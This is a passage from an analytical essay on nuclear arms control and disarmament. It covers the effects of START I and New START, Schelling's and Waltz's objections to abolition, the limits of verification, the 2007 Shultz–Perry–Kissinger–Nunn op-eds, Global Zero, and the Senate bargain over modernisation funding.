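The steepest cut began on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow made American officials worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on ships, without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev promised similar steps eight days later. The United States has since cut its short-range nuclear weapons by more than 90 per cent.

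About 60 per cent of the American reduction therefore came in two bursts, each following a president's own decision. START I deserves some credit for the first, because George H. W. Bush also took off alert early some missiles that the treaty would have required him to remove later. George W. Bush had signed a treaty with Russia in 2002, but it limited only deployed strategic warheads, so he could have kept the rest in storage. Both men could make such large cuts because they no longer expected a war with Moscow.

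### A path downward

Krepon places START I in the "apogee" of arms control in the late 1980s and early 1990s. On this view, each treaty made the next possible, as officials learned to count weapons, exchange data and trust inspections. Anyone who credits the treaties with the reductions has to show that governments would otherwise have kept more weapons, or built more after relations soured.

The best evidence that the treaties led toward disarmament comes from the Soviet collapse. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited thousands of strategic warheads, and the United States used a protocol to START I to commit them to giving these weapons up. All three had done so by 1996. Because START I was already signed, diplomats did not have to invent limits and inspections while the Soviet state was falling apart. The inspections also let each side see that the other was removing its missiles.

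This supports a modest version of Krepon's view, in which treaties made reductions more orderly and harder to reverse. It does not support the idea that the treaties of 1963 and 1972 started the reductions, since the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986. The practitioners' approach also did not continue toward zero. After New START expired in February 2026, no treaty limited American or Russian strategic forces.

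### A tool of American advantage

Cameron's study of START compares what each side wanted in 1985 with what it had obtained by 1991. Moscow wanted new limits on missile defences, a ban on long-range cruise missiles carried by ships or aircraft, no special cuts in its heavy missiles, and the right to keep mobile missiles. It achieved only the last of these aims, and had to accept limits on the missiles' movement that made them easier to find.

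American officials defended their position by appealing to strategic stability. They had some grounds for calling Soviet heavy missiles destabilising, because the missiles threatened American silos and were vulnerable in their own. But they played down the growing accuracy of the Trident II submarine missile, which threatened Soviet silos in the same way. Admiral Crowe was franker in private, telling Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." Gorbachev complained that American concessions were trivial, "just sunflower seeds".

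The evidence that the terms favoured Washington is strong, and such terms fit what Maurer calls arms control for advantage. Cameron argues that the United States won because it could hold out longer as the Soviet economy declined. If he is right, a stronger Soviet government would have obtained tighter limits on American weapons. This is plausible, because Moscow stopped insisting on limits to missile defence only in September 1989, when it badly needed Western help.

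It is less clear that the treaty itself changed the balance of power. The Soviet Union ceased to exist five months after signing it, and 104 of the 308 heavy missiles, the SS-18s, were in Kazakhstan, which could hardly have maintained them. Some Soviet officials had also wanted to rely less on silos for their own reasons. One-sided terms could still reduce the danger of war. The SS-18s carried about three warheads for each of America's 1,000 silos before the cuts and about one and a half afterwards. This made a Soviet first strike less feasible, though the treaty did much less to constrain an American one.

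### An oversold process

Trachtenberg agrees that the two governments wanted different things, but thinks Moscow gained more from the bargain. American officials had predicted that the Soviet Union would have less need for new missiles if the United States gave up missile defences, but Soviet strategic warheads roughly quadrupled after 1972. Officials had also promised lower military spending and a more predictable relationship, and he finds little sign of either. He adds that Russia later violated the INF Treaty.

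The predictions did fail, but a build-up that followed a treaty was not necessarily caused by it. The United States had deployed MIRVs four years before the Soviet Union, and both sides used the same gap in SALT I to multiply their warheads. Trachtenberg believes Moscow was seeking superiority, but Soviet sources cited in *Negotiating Primacy* suggest that fear also drove the build-up. By 1979 the Soviet Union had strengthened only enough silos for about 300 of its land-based missiles to survive an American attack, less than half the number American analysts supposed.

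To show that the treaties did little for security, Trachtenberg would need evidence that the Soviet Union would not have built a larger arsenal without them. The 1972 freeze on silos makes that doubtful. He also claims that Russia did not follow America's example after the Cold War. That may be true of modernisation, which Russia pursued earlier, but its total stockpile has fallen from about 35,000 warheads in 1991 to 5,420, a proportional cut at least as large as America's.

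Trachtenberg observes that the Nixon and Carter administrations told the Senate that SALT would benefit the United States only if Congress also paid for new weapons. The Senate later approved New START after similar assurances. He complains that the United States often failed to build what it had promised, while disarmers object to making such promises part of the bargain at all.

### A managed race

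Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973, made this objection in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She argued that the superpowers used negotiations to manage their arms race together, agreeing on limits that constrained other countries or required little of the superpowers themselves. The Partial Test Ban and SALT I largely support her argument. Even Hedley Bull, who had helped found arms control, observed that the treaties served the superpowers' joint interest in "the existing distribution of power", as Cameron reports. But Myrdal wrote before the INF Treaty, which required both superpowers to give up weapons they valued.

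American records from the early 1980s offer more direct evidence that arms control could protect weapons programmes. In April 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan that they needed a dramatic proposal "to reverse the momentum of the peace movement". Reagan proposed deep cuts in ballistic missiles the next month. After the House voted against money for the MX missile that December, he appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft to rescue it. The commission recommended 100 MX missiles, a smaller mobile missile and further arms control as a single package. *Negotiating Primacy* describes how the package won over enough of Congress to save a reduced MX programme, in exchange for mostly cosmetic changes to the American negotiating position.

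This nearly fits Falk's objection, since an offer of arms control helped to stop a movement that was making progress. But the movement was asking for a freeze, and the offer eventually led to START I.

Kjølv Egeland, a Norwegian political scientist, extends the argument to the end of the Cold War. In *Who stole disarmament?* (Egeland, 2020), he criticises campaigners who want to revive the cooperation of the late 1980s and 1990s. He argues that governments in those years were not on course for abolition and came to justify their remaining weapons as a hedge against "future uncertainties". In his view, exaggerating past progress makes the established method look better than it was and discredits newer ones, such as stigmatising the weapons. In *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (Egeland, 2021), he challenges the common view that managed nuclear possession is a practical compromise between anarchy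 and prompt disarmament.

Egeland is right that the reductions were not a plan for abolition. But arms control prevented abolition only if public pressure would otherwise have grown until governments gave up their weapons. Protest was strongest around 1960 and in the early 1980s, when talks had produced little, and weak for most of the period between, when governments were signing treaties. That fits the idea that agreements calm the public. Yet neither peak put enough pressure on any nuclear-armed government to make it disarm, and governments usually responded to protest with another treaty. Without the treaties, the protests might have lasted longer and won more, or governments might have kept building weapons.

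What governments did with the weapons they removed is better evidence of their intentions. In 2013 the United States held about 2,500 warheads in reserve, more than the 2,150 it had deployed. It has also kept roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads at a plant in Texas and, in Tennessee, perhaps 4,000 of the second-stage components that give thermonuclear weapons most of their power.

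## Whether a world without nuclear weapons would be stable

The strongest argument against abolition is that in a crisis, states would race to rebuild their arsenals, and the first to finish could coerce or attack the others. Proponents of this argument can grant that every state might one day dismantle its bombs. A government with thousands of plutonium cores in storage could still rebuild quickly, and even one that destroyed every core would still employ people who knew how to make more.

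### Schelling's "nervous world"

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that hardly anyone in the disarmament debate had asked why a world without nuclear weapons should be safer than one with some. He pointed out that the world had none in 1939, yet by 1945 the United States had invented, built and used them. A country building them from zero after abolition would not have to invent them first.

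In 1976 Schelling asked what it means to "have" the bomb, and compared the question to asking whether Switzerland has an army. He answered that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. What matters is how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. Schelling thought India, which has already built some, might need a few weeks. Abolition would make governments take longer to build weapons, but they could still do it.

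He expected governments to prepare to rebuild their nuclear weapons. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, so a "responsible" government would hide some and assume that others had done the same. When a major war looked likely, they would all start building bombs. The first to succeed might bomb its enemies' nuclear facilities, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in to dismantle them. It might also strike the enemy's leadership and demand surrender. Former nuclear powers would therefore keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of targets, and "any war could become a nuclear war".

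Schelling did not estimate how likely any of this was. He also said things might go better if governments made it known that they would promptly match any rearmament, or if they agreed in a crisis to build small, equal arsenals under the inspections already in place.

He cited a 2008 essay by the political scientist Charles Glaser as one of the few to question the goal of abolition openly. In 1998, Glaser had argued in the journal Survival that the danger depends on relations between the major powers. While they are on good terms, their arsenals pose little threat to one another, so disarmament gains them little. If relations later turn bad, disarmed states may race to rearm.

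### What a two-month lead is worth

Suppose State A needs six months to restart bomb production and State B needs eight, and each can then make five bombs a month. If both start rearming on the same day, A will have ten bombs when B's production begins.

The effect of A's bombs depends on how B has arranged its factories. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that each bomb has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the site it is aimed at. If B relies on a chain of four sites, each doing one part of the work, A needs to destroy only one of them. If A aimed one bomb at each, the whole chain would survive about once in 600 attacks. If B has four complete sites, any of which could do the whole job, A must destroy them all, and eight bombs, two for each site, would give it about an 85 per cent chance. Against 20 complete sites, ten bombs would destroy about eight and leave 12, and B would soon be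 able to retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own.

Dispersal therefore protects B only if the sites duplicate one another. Schelling made the same point about proposals to store warheads apart from their missiles. An enemy could then disable the force by destroying only the warheads, only the missiles or only the transport between them.

The lead also depends on when B finds out. It equals the difference in rebuilding times plus any delay before B begins.

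| Months needed by A and B | When B begins | A's lead | A's bombs when B's production starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | Same day | 2 months | 10 |
| 6 and 8 | 3 months later | 5 months | 25 |
| 8 and 8 | Same day | None | 0 |
| 8 and 8 | 3 months later | 3 months | 15 |

On these figures, A gains more from three months of secret work than from its two-month technical advantage. Even if both sides could rebuild equally fast, A would still lead unless B noticed the work at once.

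The stability of a disarmed world also depends on what preparations a treaty allows. *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (Perkovich and Acton, 2009) considers a state that had already designed its bomb, made all the non-nuclear parts and learned to shape the core. Such a state might need only days, or even hours, to finish the bomb after diverting the nuclear material. China made its first core in one day. In such a case, other states would detect the diversion too late to stop it.

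Strong conventional forces could make a world without nuclear weapons more stable or less. During the six months before A has a bomb, B and its allies could destroy A's factories with ordinary aircraft and missiles, and that threat might deter A from starting. But A could also attack B's factories on the first day of the race. If both have powerful air forces and exposed factories, each has a reason to attack as soon as a crisis looks serious. Schelling described the same problem in his 1958 gunfight example, with bombers as the targets instead of factories. Burying and duplicating the factories would remove most of the incentive to strike first.

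Schelling's prediction that "the urge to preempt would dominate" is therefore true of only some disarmed worlds. It fits one where the states that can rebuild nuclear weapons have a few vulnerable plants, unequal skills and poor information about one another.

### Schell's weaponless deterrence

In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could keep a disarmed world safe. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* describes his plan as a freeze, followed by an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons and then defences against them. A reader's letter to The New York Review of Books summarised his central idea, that nuclear weapons could go on deterring without existing.

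In Schell's scheme, as Perkovich and Acton describe it, the former nuclear powers would keep nuclear material, trained workers and factories ready to produce bombs within weeks. A violator would gain a short lead and then face several rebuilt arsenals. Schell and Schelling both started from the fact that knowledge of how to build bombs would survive, but Schell expected that knowledge to make a race to rebuild them pointless.

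The scheme disappointed people who had hoped to escape deterrence. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, complained in The New York Review of Books that it left the world living "in a state of nuclear deterrence". McFarlane (1984), writing from the peace movement in *The Abolition*, made the same objection and suspected Schell of choosing a route that military planners would accept. Both critics were right that deterrence would remain, but they did not address the extra time Schell's plan would allow. A false alarm could not lead to a launch within minutes, because no missile would carry a warhead.

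Perkovich and Acton found a more serious flaw in weaponless deterrence. It works only if an enemy cannot destroy the factories, so Schell proposed to disperse them once rearmament began. But inspectors would have to visit the factories beforehand to check that they were idle, which would reveal their locations and allow an enemy to attack before the dispersal. The disarmament talks of 1962 had stalled over much the same problem.

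The two authors also worried that governments would use the option to rearm that Schell's proposal left them. A leader who wanted to show resolve in a crisis could order factories to start making weapons, and the enemy might respond by racing to build its own. Michael Quinlan, formerly the top civil servant at Britain's defence ministry, concluded that a few modest arsenals kept in the background would be more stable in the long run than purely virtual ones, which consist only of the ability to build weapons.

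A longer rebuilding time would make such a signal less alarming and leave more time for diplomacy, but it would also be a weaker deterrent. Rebuilding time might lengthen without any deliberate policy. Perkovich and Acton cite the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argue that some of the skill in making nuclear weapons passes only from person to person. Making good enough components takes experienced machinists, even with computer-controlled tools. If a generation of them died without training successors, their country would have to rediscover part of the craft, and the former nuclear powers would lose their advantage over other states. The common claim that knowledge cannot be abolished is therefore true of the physics but only partly true of the workmanship. A state could prevent this loss of skill by continuing to train bomb-makers as a hedge.

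### Ten hidden bombs

Suppose two states each keep 500 single-warhead missiles in silos, and one of them hides ten more. With 500 warheads, the cheating state could destroy about 400 of the other's silos and leave 100. With 510 it would leave about 98, so the hidden warheads make almost no difference. If both states had disarmed completely, the same ten warheads would give the cheating state a nuclear monopoly until another state rebuilt.

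This is why arms control treaties have been able to tolerate cheating. When the United States checked that Moscow had destroyed its SS-20s, it aimed to confirm that fewer than 50 remained. Since most SS-20s carried three warheads, as many as 150 warheads could have escaped notice. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, argued that inspection would have to become steadily stricter as the legal number of weapons fell.

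Perkovich and Acton report two replies to Wiesner. The analyst Allan Krass pointed out that Wiesner had assumed constant distrust, but years of clean inspections might reduce it. Steve Fetter, another analyst, suggested that inspection might need to be strictest at around 100 warheads, and that states could then have enough confidence to give up the rest. Both replies require inspectors to show that a government will keep complying, but inspectors can only show that it has complied so far.

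It is also uncertain how much a state could gain from ten bombs. The Ukrainian analyst Sinovets (2017) warns that one or a few states that did not care about the stigma could set up a "nuclear dictatorship". Perkovich and Acton argue that nuclear weapons have deterred attacks on their owners, but have not protected states trying to seize and hold territory. Other countries would isolate the violator, mobilise against it and rebuild their own weapons.

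That should reassure a large country more than a small one. The United States could probably survive a few bombs and rebuild its arsenal, while a few could destroy Israel as a functioning state. A single bomb on London could do nearly the same to Britain. A treaty would have to satisfy the most vulnerable nuclear-armed government.

### How much material a state could hide

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), and governments cannot account for all they have made. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of HEU could be enough for one weapon. The table applies these amounts to US inventories from the mid-1990s, which Perkovich and Acton reproduce. The HEU figures give the weight of uranium-235, the isotope that makes HEU usable in a bomb.

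| American material | Plutonium | HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the records | 102.3 tonnes | 623.5 tonnes |
| 1 per cent of that, in weapons | about 128 | about 249 |
| Shortfall when measured | 2.8 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| The shortfall, in weapons | about 350 | about 128 |

A 1 per cent uncertainty about one country's stock is therefore enough material for about 377 weapons. The actual shortfall was enough for about 478. Perkovich and Acton put the shortfall at around a thousand weapons, which is roughly the result if a skilled laboratory needs half the IAEA's amounts. The figures are old, but the United States had already stopped making such material for weapons, so there is little later production to add.

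None of this suggests that Washington hid anything, since material sticks in pipes, leaves in waste and decays, and clerks make mistakes. Britain found 0.29 tonnes more plutonium than its records showed, an error of 9 per cent in the other direction. But another government could not tell an honest error from a theft. The United States and Britain probably kept some of the best accounts, while Russia's only comprehensive plutonium record was believed to be of payments between ministries. A former senior Chinese official told one of the authors that the uncertainties in American and Russian production exceeded China's total production.

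Inspectors can check some records against physical evidence. Neutrons leave traces in a reactor's graphite that let scientists estimate how much plutonium the reactor made. The method is much less accurate for enrichment plants and heavy-water reactors. It cannot account for material that nuclear tests have consumed, which for the United States came to at least 3.4 tonnes of plutonium and 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU). To account for American HEU to within a single weapon, inspectors would need a measurement error of less than 0.01 per cent.

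It is easier to verify the destruction of warheads that a government admits to having. The government would first declare where each warhead was. Inspectors would count the containers without opening them and attach tags and seals that showed any tampering. They would then follow the containers to a dismantling plant and watch its exits while the government's staff took the warheads apart inside. Afterward, the inspectors would put the recovered material under guard.

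The hardest part of verification is confirming that a container holds a real warhead, because the warhead's design is secret. One solution is an "information barrier", a device that measures the radiation but shows the inspector only a green or red light. It might show green for any object with at least 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the real warheads contained 5 kilograms each, their owner could remove one kilogram from each of 1,000 warheads before the test, pass every time and keep a tonne of plutonium, enough for 125 weapons. Comparing each object's radiation pattern with that of a reference warhead might prevent this, but somebody would first have to prove that the reference warhead was genuine.

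An undeclared warhead is even harder to find. Radiation detectors work only within a few metres, and shielding defeats them. No state has ever voluntarily let inspectors go anywhere at any time, although South Africa came close after dismantling its bombs. Schelling thought the possibility of a whistle-blower was the only threat to a hidden stockpile. Perkovich and Acton would encourage whistle-blowers by obliging every state to require its citizens to report violations to an international body.

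Schelling's claim about hidden material therefore stands. No inspectorate could be sure that a country that once had thousands of bombs had not kept a few dozen. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing a new production programme, which needs buildings, staff and supplies, and in the rearmament race this is the violation they would most need to detect early.

### Who would act on a violation

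Early detection does not help if governments use the extra time to argue. In the model, three months of debate would help A as much as three months of secrecy, unless B began to rebuild during the debate. B would then also be breaking the treaty, unless the treaty allowed a matching response.

Perkovich and Acton expect most violations to be ambiguous. They imagine that, during a crisis with Egypt, Israel is caught secretly making centrifuges and says they are for a peaceful enrichment plant. The United States would probably want a milder response than Russia or China. If the suspect were Japan, China might disagree with the United States. A violator might have its bombs ready by the time the evidence was beyond dispute.

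The natural enforcer of a ban on nuclear weapons is the UN Security Council, but any of its five permanent members can veto action against itself or an ally. Bernard Baruch tried to remove the veto from nuclear matters in 1946. Perkovich and Acton doubt that all five would give it up, and predict that India would demand one too because China has one. A separate enforcement body could avoid the veto, but its orders might contradict the Council's. Automatic penalties would avoid a debate over each violation, but few governments would commit their armed forces before seeing the case.

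The analyst Roger Speed proposed in 1994 that the Council should control a small nuclear force and use it, by majority vote, against a state that cheated. Perkovich and Acton reply that if governments trusted one another enough to hand over their bombs, they would have little need for the force. They are more hopeful about limiting the right to withdraw from a treaty. North Korea withdrew from the NPT after inspectors had caught it breaking the rules, and a new treaty could forbid withdrawal in such cases.

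Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks disarmament would itself improve enforcement. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he argues that governments with large arsenals can tolerate a new nuclear state, but that in a disarmed world such complacency "would be more obviously imprudent". He would also let states deploy missile defences, which might stop much of an attack by ten missiles, though not one by a thousand. His point about incentives is plausible, but the permanent members of the UN Security Council already had good reasons to stop Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and they disagreed over all three because they also had trade and alliances to protect. Perkovich and Acton conclude that enforcement would depend on relations among the United States, Russia and China, which no treaty can guarantee.

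### The alternative to a disarmed world

Sagan wrote his 2010 essay as one half of a debate with Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist theorist of international relations. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz credited nuclear weapons with 65 years of peace among the major powers and argued that abolishing them would "make the world safe for the fighting of World War III". He expected any sensible government to cheat on an agreement to go to zero, since others might, and thought the first real threat to a state's existence would set off a "mad scramble to rearm". *The Illogic of Zero* (2010) adds that neither close trade in 1914 nor the League of Nations in the 1930s prevented a world war.

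Waltz claimed that states with nuclear weapons had never fought one another. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan cited the Kargil War of 1999 as a counterexample. More than a thousand Indian and Pakistani soldiers died in that war, which began after Pakistan's generals sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir because they thought their new bomb would protect them. Sagan also thought Waltz was wrong to compare abolition with the two-sided deterrence of the Cold War, which was over. He expected that a world that failed to disarm would have many more nuclear states, from which terrorists could steal or buy a weapon.

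Sagan weakened his case by conceding that he would keep the arsenal if the United States faced an aggressive leader like Hitler. This makes the case for abolition depend on who governs the great powers. He wrote that Russia and China posed no such threat, but fewer people would say that of Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Waltz treated several decades without a great-power war as proof that deterrence is reliable, but even if deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would last 65 years without a failure about half the time.

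Perkovich and Acton invited critics from 13 countries to respond to their study, and discussed the replies in *What's Next?* Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, argued that nuclear weapons restrain the great powers and that the problem is human nature. Brad Roberts, an American strategist, asked how the major powers could act as "global sheriffs" against a nuclear-armed challenger without nuclear weapons of their own. From the other side, the Pakistani-born physicist Zia Mian, the retired Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang and Schell complained that so much attention to obstacles made the idea of abolition less compelling.

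The original study's answer to Miller and Roberts was that governments would refuse to take the last step if the danger of a major war looked real, so abolition would happen only once it was safe. Glaser's argument shows that this answer is incomplete, because relations good enough to permit abolition may not last, and the treaty would have to survive a later period of hostility. The arrangement of factories and rebuilding times therefore matters even to people who expect political relations to improve before abolition.

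The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar proposed reducing the world's arsenals to a few hundred weapons in total, stopping there at least for a time, and keeping those weapons in the background of politics. He thought this would bring many of the benefits of abolition with none of its alleged dangers. At that level, ten hidden bombs would matter fairly little, provided the legal ones were at sea or otherwise hard to destroy. But the same few countries would still own the legal weapons, and Perkovich and Acton report that states without the bomb regard any number above zero as unfair.

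Schelling never weighed his nervous world against the existing one, and neither did most of his critics. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 report does set the alternatives side by side. Invented numbers can illustrate what the comparison depends on. If deterrence fails once in 500 years and kills 500 million people, the average is a million deaths a year. If a rearmament race in a disarmed world ends in nuclear war once every 50 years, but with so few bombs that 10 million die each time, the average is 200,000 a year. The disarmed world would then have nuclear wars ten times as often but 800,000 fewer deaths a year. That saving disappears if abolition also allows one extra conventional world war every 75 years that kills 60 million, or 800,000 a year. On these figures, Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons prevent conventional wars is a stronger objection to abolition than Schelling's rearmament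 race.

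## The 2007 op-eds, Global Zero and the New START bargain

Abolition had recently become respectable in Washington when Schelling published his doubts about it in 2009. On 4 January 2007, four retired officials endorsed it in The Wall Street Journal: George Shultz, who had gone to the Reykjavik summit with Reagan; William Perry, who had been Clinton's defence secretary; Sam Nunn, who had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee; and Henry Kissinger. Kissinger's support was the most surprising, because after Reykjavik he had warned against Soviet talk of abolition.

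### Why four Cold War officials endorsed zero

The article grew out of a conference at Stanford University, where Shultz and the physicist Sidney Drell had invited officials and scientists to reconsider what Reagan and Gorbachev attempted at Reykjavik. Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2011) reprinted it with three later articles in the booklet *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*. They accepted that nuclear weapons had been essential to security during the Cold War, but thought that relying on them had since become "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". Deterrence was not designed for terrorists, who may have no territory to retaliate against. New nuclear states had not spent years building safeguards against accidents and unauthorised launches, as Washington and Moscow had. Mutual deterrence would also be hard to reproduce among many enemies.

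If, hypothetically, one pair of hostile nuclear states had a 0.2 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance over 50 years would be about 10 per cent. With six such pairs, it would be about 45 per cent.

This was an argument against having more nuclear states, and did not by itself require the existing ones to disarm. The four men linked preventing proliferation to disarmament through the NPT. They argued that governments without the bomb had grown sceptical of the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, and that a joint effort toward abolition would strengthen the attempts to stop North Korea and Iran. Without the goal of abolition, they wrote, smaller measures would not seem "fair or urgent".

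The evidence for this was mixed. Egeland objects to their 2008 claim that the spread of nuclear weapons was "accelerating", since eight of the ten states that have ever built them had done so by the 1970s. Their case was stronger on bomb-making materials, which more than 40 countries then held. But by their own count, that number had fallen to 28 by 2013 without any nuclear power giving up its weapons.

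The four proposed familiar near-term steps. They called for substantial cuts to the forces of all nuclear powers, more warning time for missile crews and presidents before a launch, and the elimination of short-range weapons meant for forward deployment. They also wanted the Senate to approve the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and governments to guard their bomb materials better, stop producing more for weapons, bring uranium enrichment under control and try harder to settle regional conflicts. The article gave no date for reaching zero and did not describe the last stage.

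Abolitionists were still delighted. David Krieger, who led an American disarmament group, wrote in *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world* (2007) that the article was amazing less for what it proposed than for who wrote it. The Global Security Institute's *GSI eNewsletter* (2007) called it "seminal" and said that the institute and similar groups had been working for the same things for years.

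### The later articles and the weapons laboratories

In January 2008 the four compared abolition to a very tall mountain whose top nobody could yet see, and proposed climbing to higher ground where it might come into view. They asked Washington and Moscow to continue START I's inspections after the treaty expired in December 2009 and to discard any remaining Cold War plans for massive attacks. They also recalled that in August 2007 an American bomber had carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and that for 36 hours nobody knew the warheads were missing.

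Shultz and colleagues took up a different subject in January 2010, while American and Russian diplomats were negotiating a successor to START I. In "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent", they praised the three weapons laboratories, complained of deep cuts to laboratory budgets, and called for "significant investments" in the factories and laboratories that support the arsenal. They wrote that the country needed people who could maintain that arsenal "whatever its size, for as long as the nation's security requires it".

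In March 2011 they returned to the weaknesses of deterrence, arguing that nuclear weapons had not kept Soviet troops out of Hungary, Czechoslovakia or Afghanistan, and that continued reliance on them was encouraging, "or at least excusing", their spread. But they also wrote that America must keep a reliable stockpile as long as nuclear weapons existed, and that American and Russian cuts would reach an "inherent limit" if other countries expanded their arsenals. They partly anticipated the objection that a world without nuclear weapons would be unstable, writing that such a world would differ from today's in more than the absence of the weapons.

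In their March 2013 article *Next Steps in Reducing Nuclear Risks*, Kissinger, Shultz, Perry and Nunn set three conditions for further cuts to American forces. Russia would have to reciprocate strictly, inspectors would have to be able to verify the cuts, and Congress would have to provide "adequate and stable funding" for the arsenal.

This was a considerable change from the 2007 article, which had not mentioned paying for the arsenal. There is a technical case for such spending. A government with a few hundred warheads can tolerate fewer unreliable ones than a government with thousands to spare. The scientists who maintain warheads are also among the people who would verify that other countries had destroyed theirs. But politics probably mattered more. By 2013 the Senate had shown what it wanted in exchange for a treaty, and the four recommended their approach as likely to win support in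 legislatures.

### Global Zero

One hundred political, military, business and civic leaders launched Global Zero in Paris on 9 December 2008 and signed a declaration calling for a binding, verified agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons by a fixed date. The four had not set a deadline. In its launch announcement, Global Zero (2008) published a poll of 21 countries in which 76 per cent of people favoured such an agreement, including 77 per cent in the United States and 69 per cent in Russia. The pollsters told respondents to assume that monitors would check every country's compliance, so the poll left out sceptics' main worry, which is verification.

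The following June the campaign published a four-phase plan (Global Zero 2009) that covered every warhead, including stored and short-range ones, which no Cold War treaty had done.

| Years | Negotiations | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | The United States and Russia agree on deep cuts | 1,000 each by 2018 |
| 2014–2018 | All nuclear-armed states join an agreement | 500 each for the United States and Russia by 2021; the others freeze until 2018, then cut in proportion |
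| 2019–2023 | All states able to build nuclear weapons ratify a treaty on zero | |
| 2024–2030 | No further negotiations | Every arsenal half its 2021 size by 2025, and zero by 2030 |

The dismantling programme was ambitious but possible. America and Russia had about 22,400 intact warheads in 2009, including retired ones, and were dismantling about 800 a year between them. At that rate, getting down to 1,000 each would have taken around 25 years. Global Zero wanted them to return to their historical averages of 1,000 a year in America and 1,500 in Russia, which would have cut the time to about eight years. It also pointed out that they had retired and destroyed more than 40,000 warheads in the previous 20 years, about twice as many as the plan required.

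That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because those warheads were surplus and both governments were keeping plenty. A single state could also block the plan, since the second-phase agreement would take effect only when every nuclear-armed state had ratified it, and the treaty on zero only when every state able to build a bomb had done so. The two governments never started the negotiations on 1,000 warheads that the first phase called for. Global Zero later moved its target date to 2045 and suspended its operations at the end of 2023.

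### Obama's two promises in Prague

Perry was one of several advisers who persuaded Barack Obama to take up nuclear reductions in his 2008 campaign, according to Physics Today's *Obama aiming for a nuclear weapons free world*. On 5 April 2009, less than three months after taking office, Obama spoke on the subject to a large crowd in Prague.

Obama (2009), in *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, promised "to seek the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons". He added that this might not happen in his lifetime, though he was only 47. He then promised that as long as nuclear weapons existed, the United States would keep "a safe, secure, and effective arsenal" to deter its enemies and defend its allies.

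The two promises are logically compatible, but maintaining an arsenal requires money every year, while seeking a world without nuclear weapons has no schedule. If every nuclear-armed government made the same promise about its arsenal and kept it strictly, none would disarm until the others had. Only a joint agreement could resolve this deadlock, and Obama hoped eventually to include every nuclear-weapon state in the reductions.

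Obama also said that in the meantime he would sign a new treaty with Russia by the end of the year, pursue ratification of the test ban "immediately and aggressively", and seek a treaty to stop the production of bomb materials. The two countries signed their treaty just over three months late. Obama never brought the test ban to a vote in the Senate, and governments have still not negotiated a treaty on bomb materials.

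### What New START limited

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. *The New START Treaty* (Woolf, 2010) describes a separate limit of 800 on deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, meant to stop either side from keeping a large number of empty silos and submarine tubes ready for use.

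START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors checked how many warheads a missile was actually carrying, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The rule for bombers was much less exact, counting each as one warhead however many weapons it could hold. Sixty B-52s with 20 cruise missiles apiece could deliver 1,200 warheads but would count as only 60 toward the limit of 1,550. START I would have counted the same aircraft as 600.

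A country with those 60 bombers could therefore have 1,490 warheads on missiles and 1,200 more for its aircraft, or 2,690 in all, without breaking the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists complained that New START did not require either side to destroy any warheads, and allowed almost as many deployed ones as the treaty George W. Bush had signed in 2002. Arms controllers could defend the bomber rule as stabilizing, because aircraft take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. They valued the treaty mainly for restoring the inspections that had ended when START I expired.

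### The price in the Senate

Under the Constitution, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so Obama needed at least nine Republicans if everyone voted. Republicans began bargaining before there was a treaty. On 15 December 2009, 41 senators, including every Republican, wrote to Obama with requirements for both the treaty and the modernisation of the arsenal, as a senator recalled in the Congressional Record (2010). The senator argued that "political reality" required pairing the treaty with modernisation.

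In February 2010 Obama asked for nearly 10 per cent more for weapons work at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that builds and maintains American warheads. In May he presented a ten-year, $80 billion plan for that work. Linton Brooks, who had run the agency under George W. Bush, said "I'd have killed for that budget", a remark the Arms Control Association often quoted.

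Jon Kyl of Arizona, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, wanted more. In August, The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010) reported that he denied setting a price for his support but said the commitment he sought could cost up to $10 billion more than Obama had pledged. He also wanted to see Congress appropriate the money. In September, Congress passed a stopgap budget that held almost every other programme at the previous year's level but gave the NNSA its increase, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

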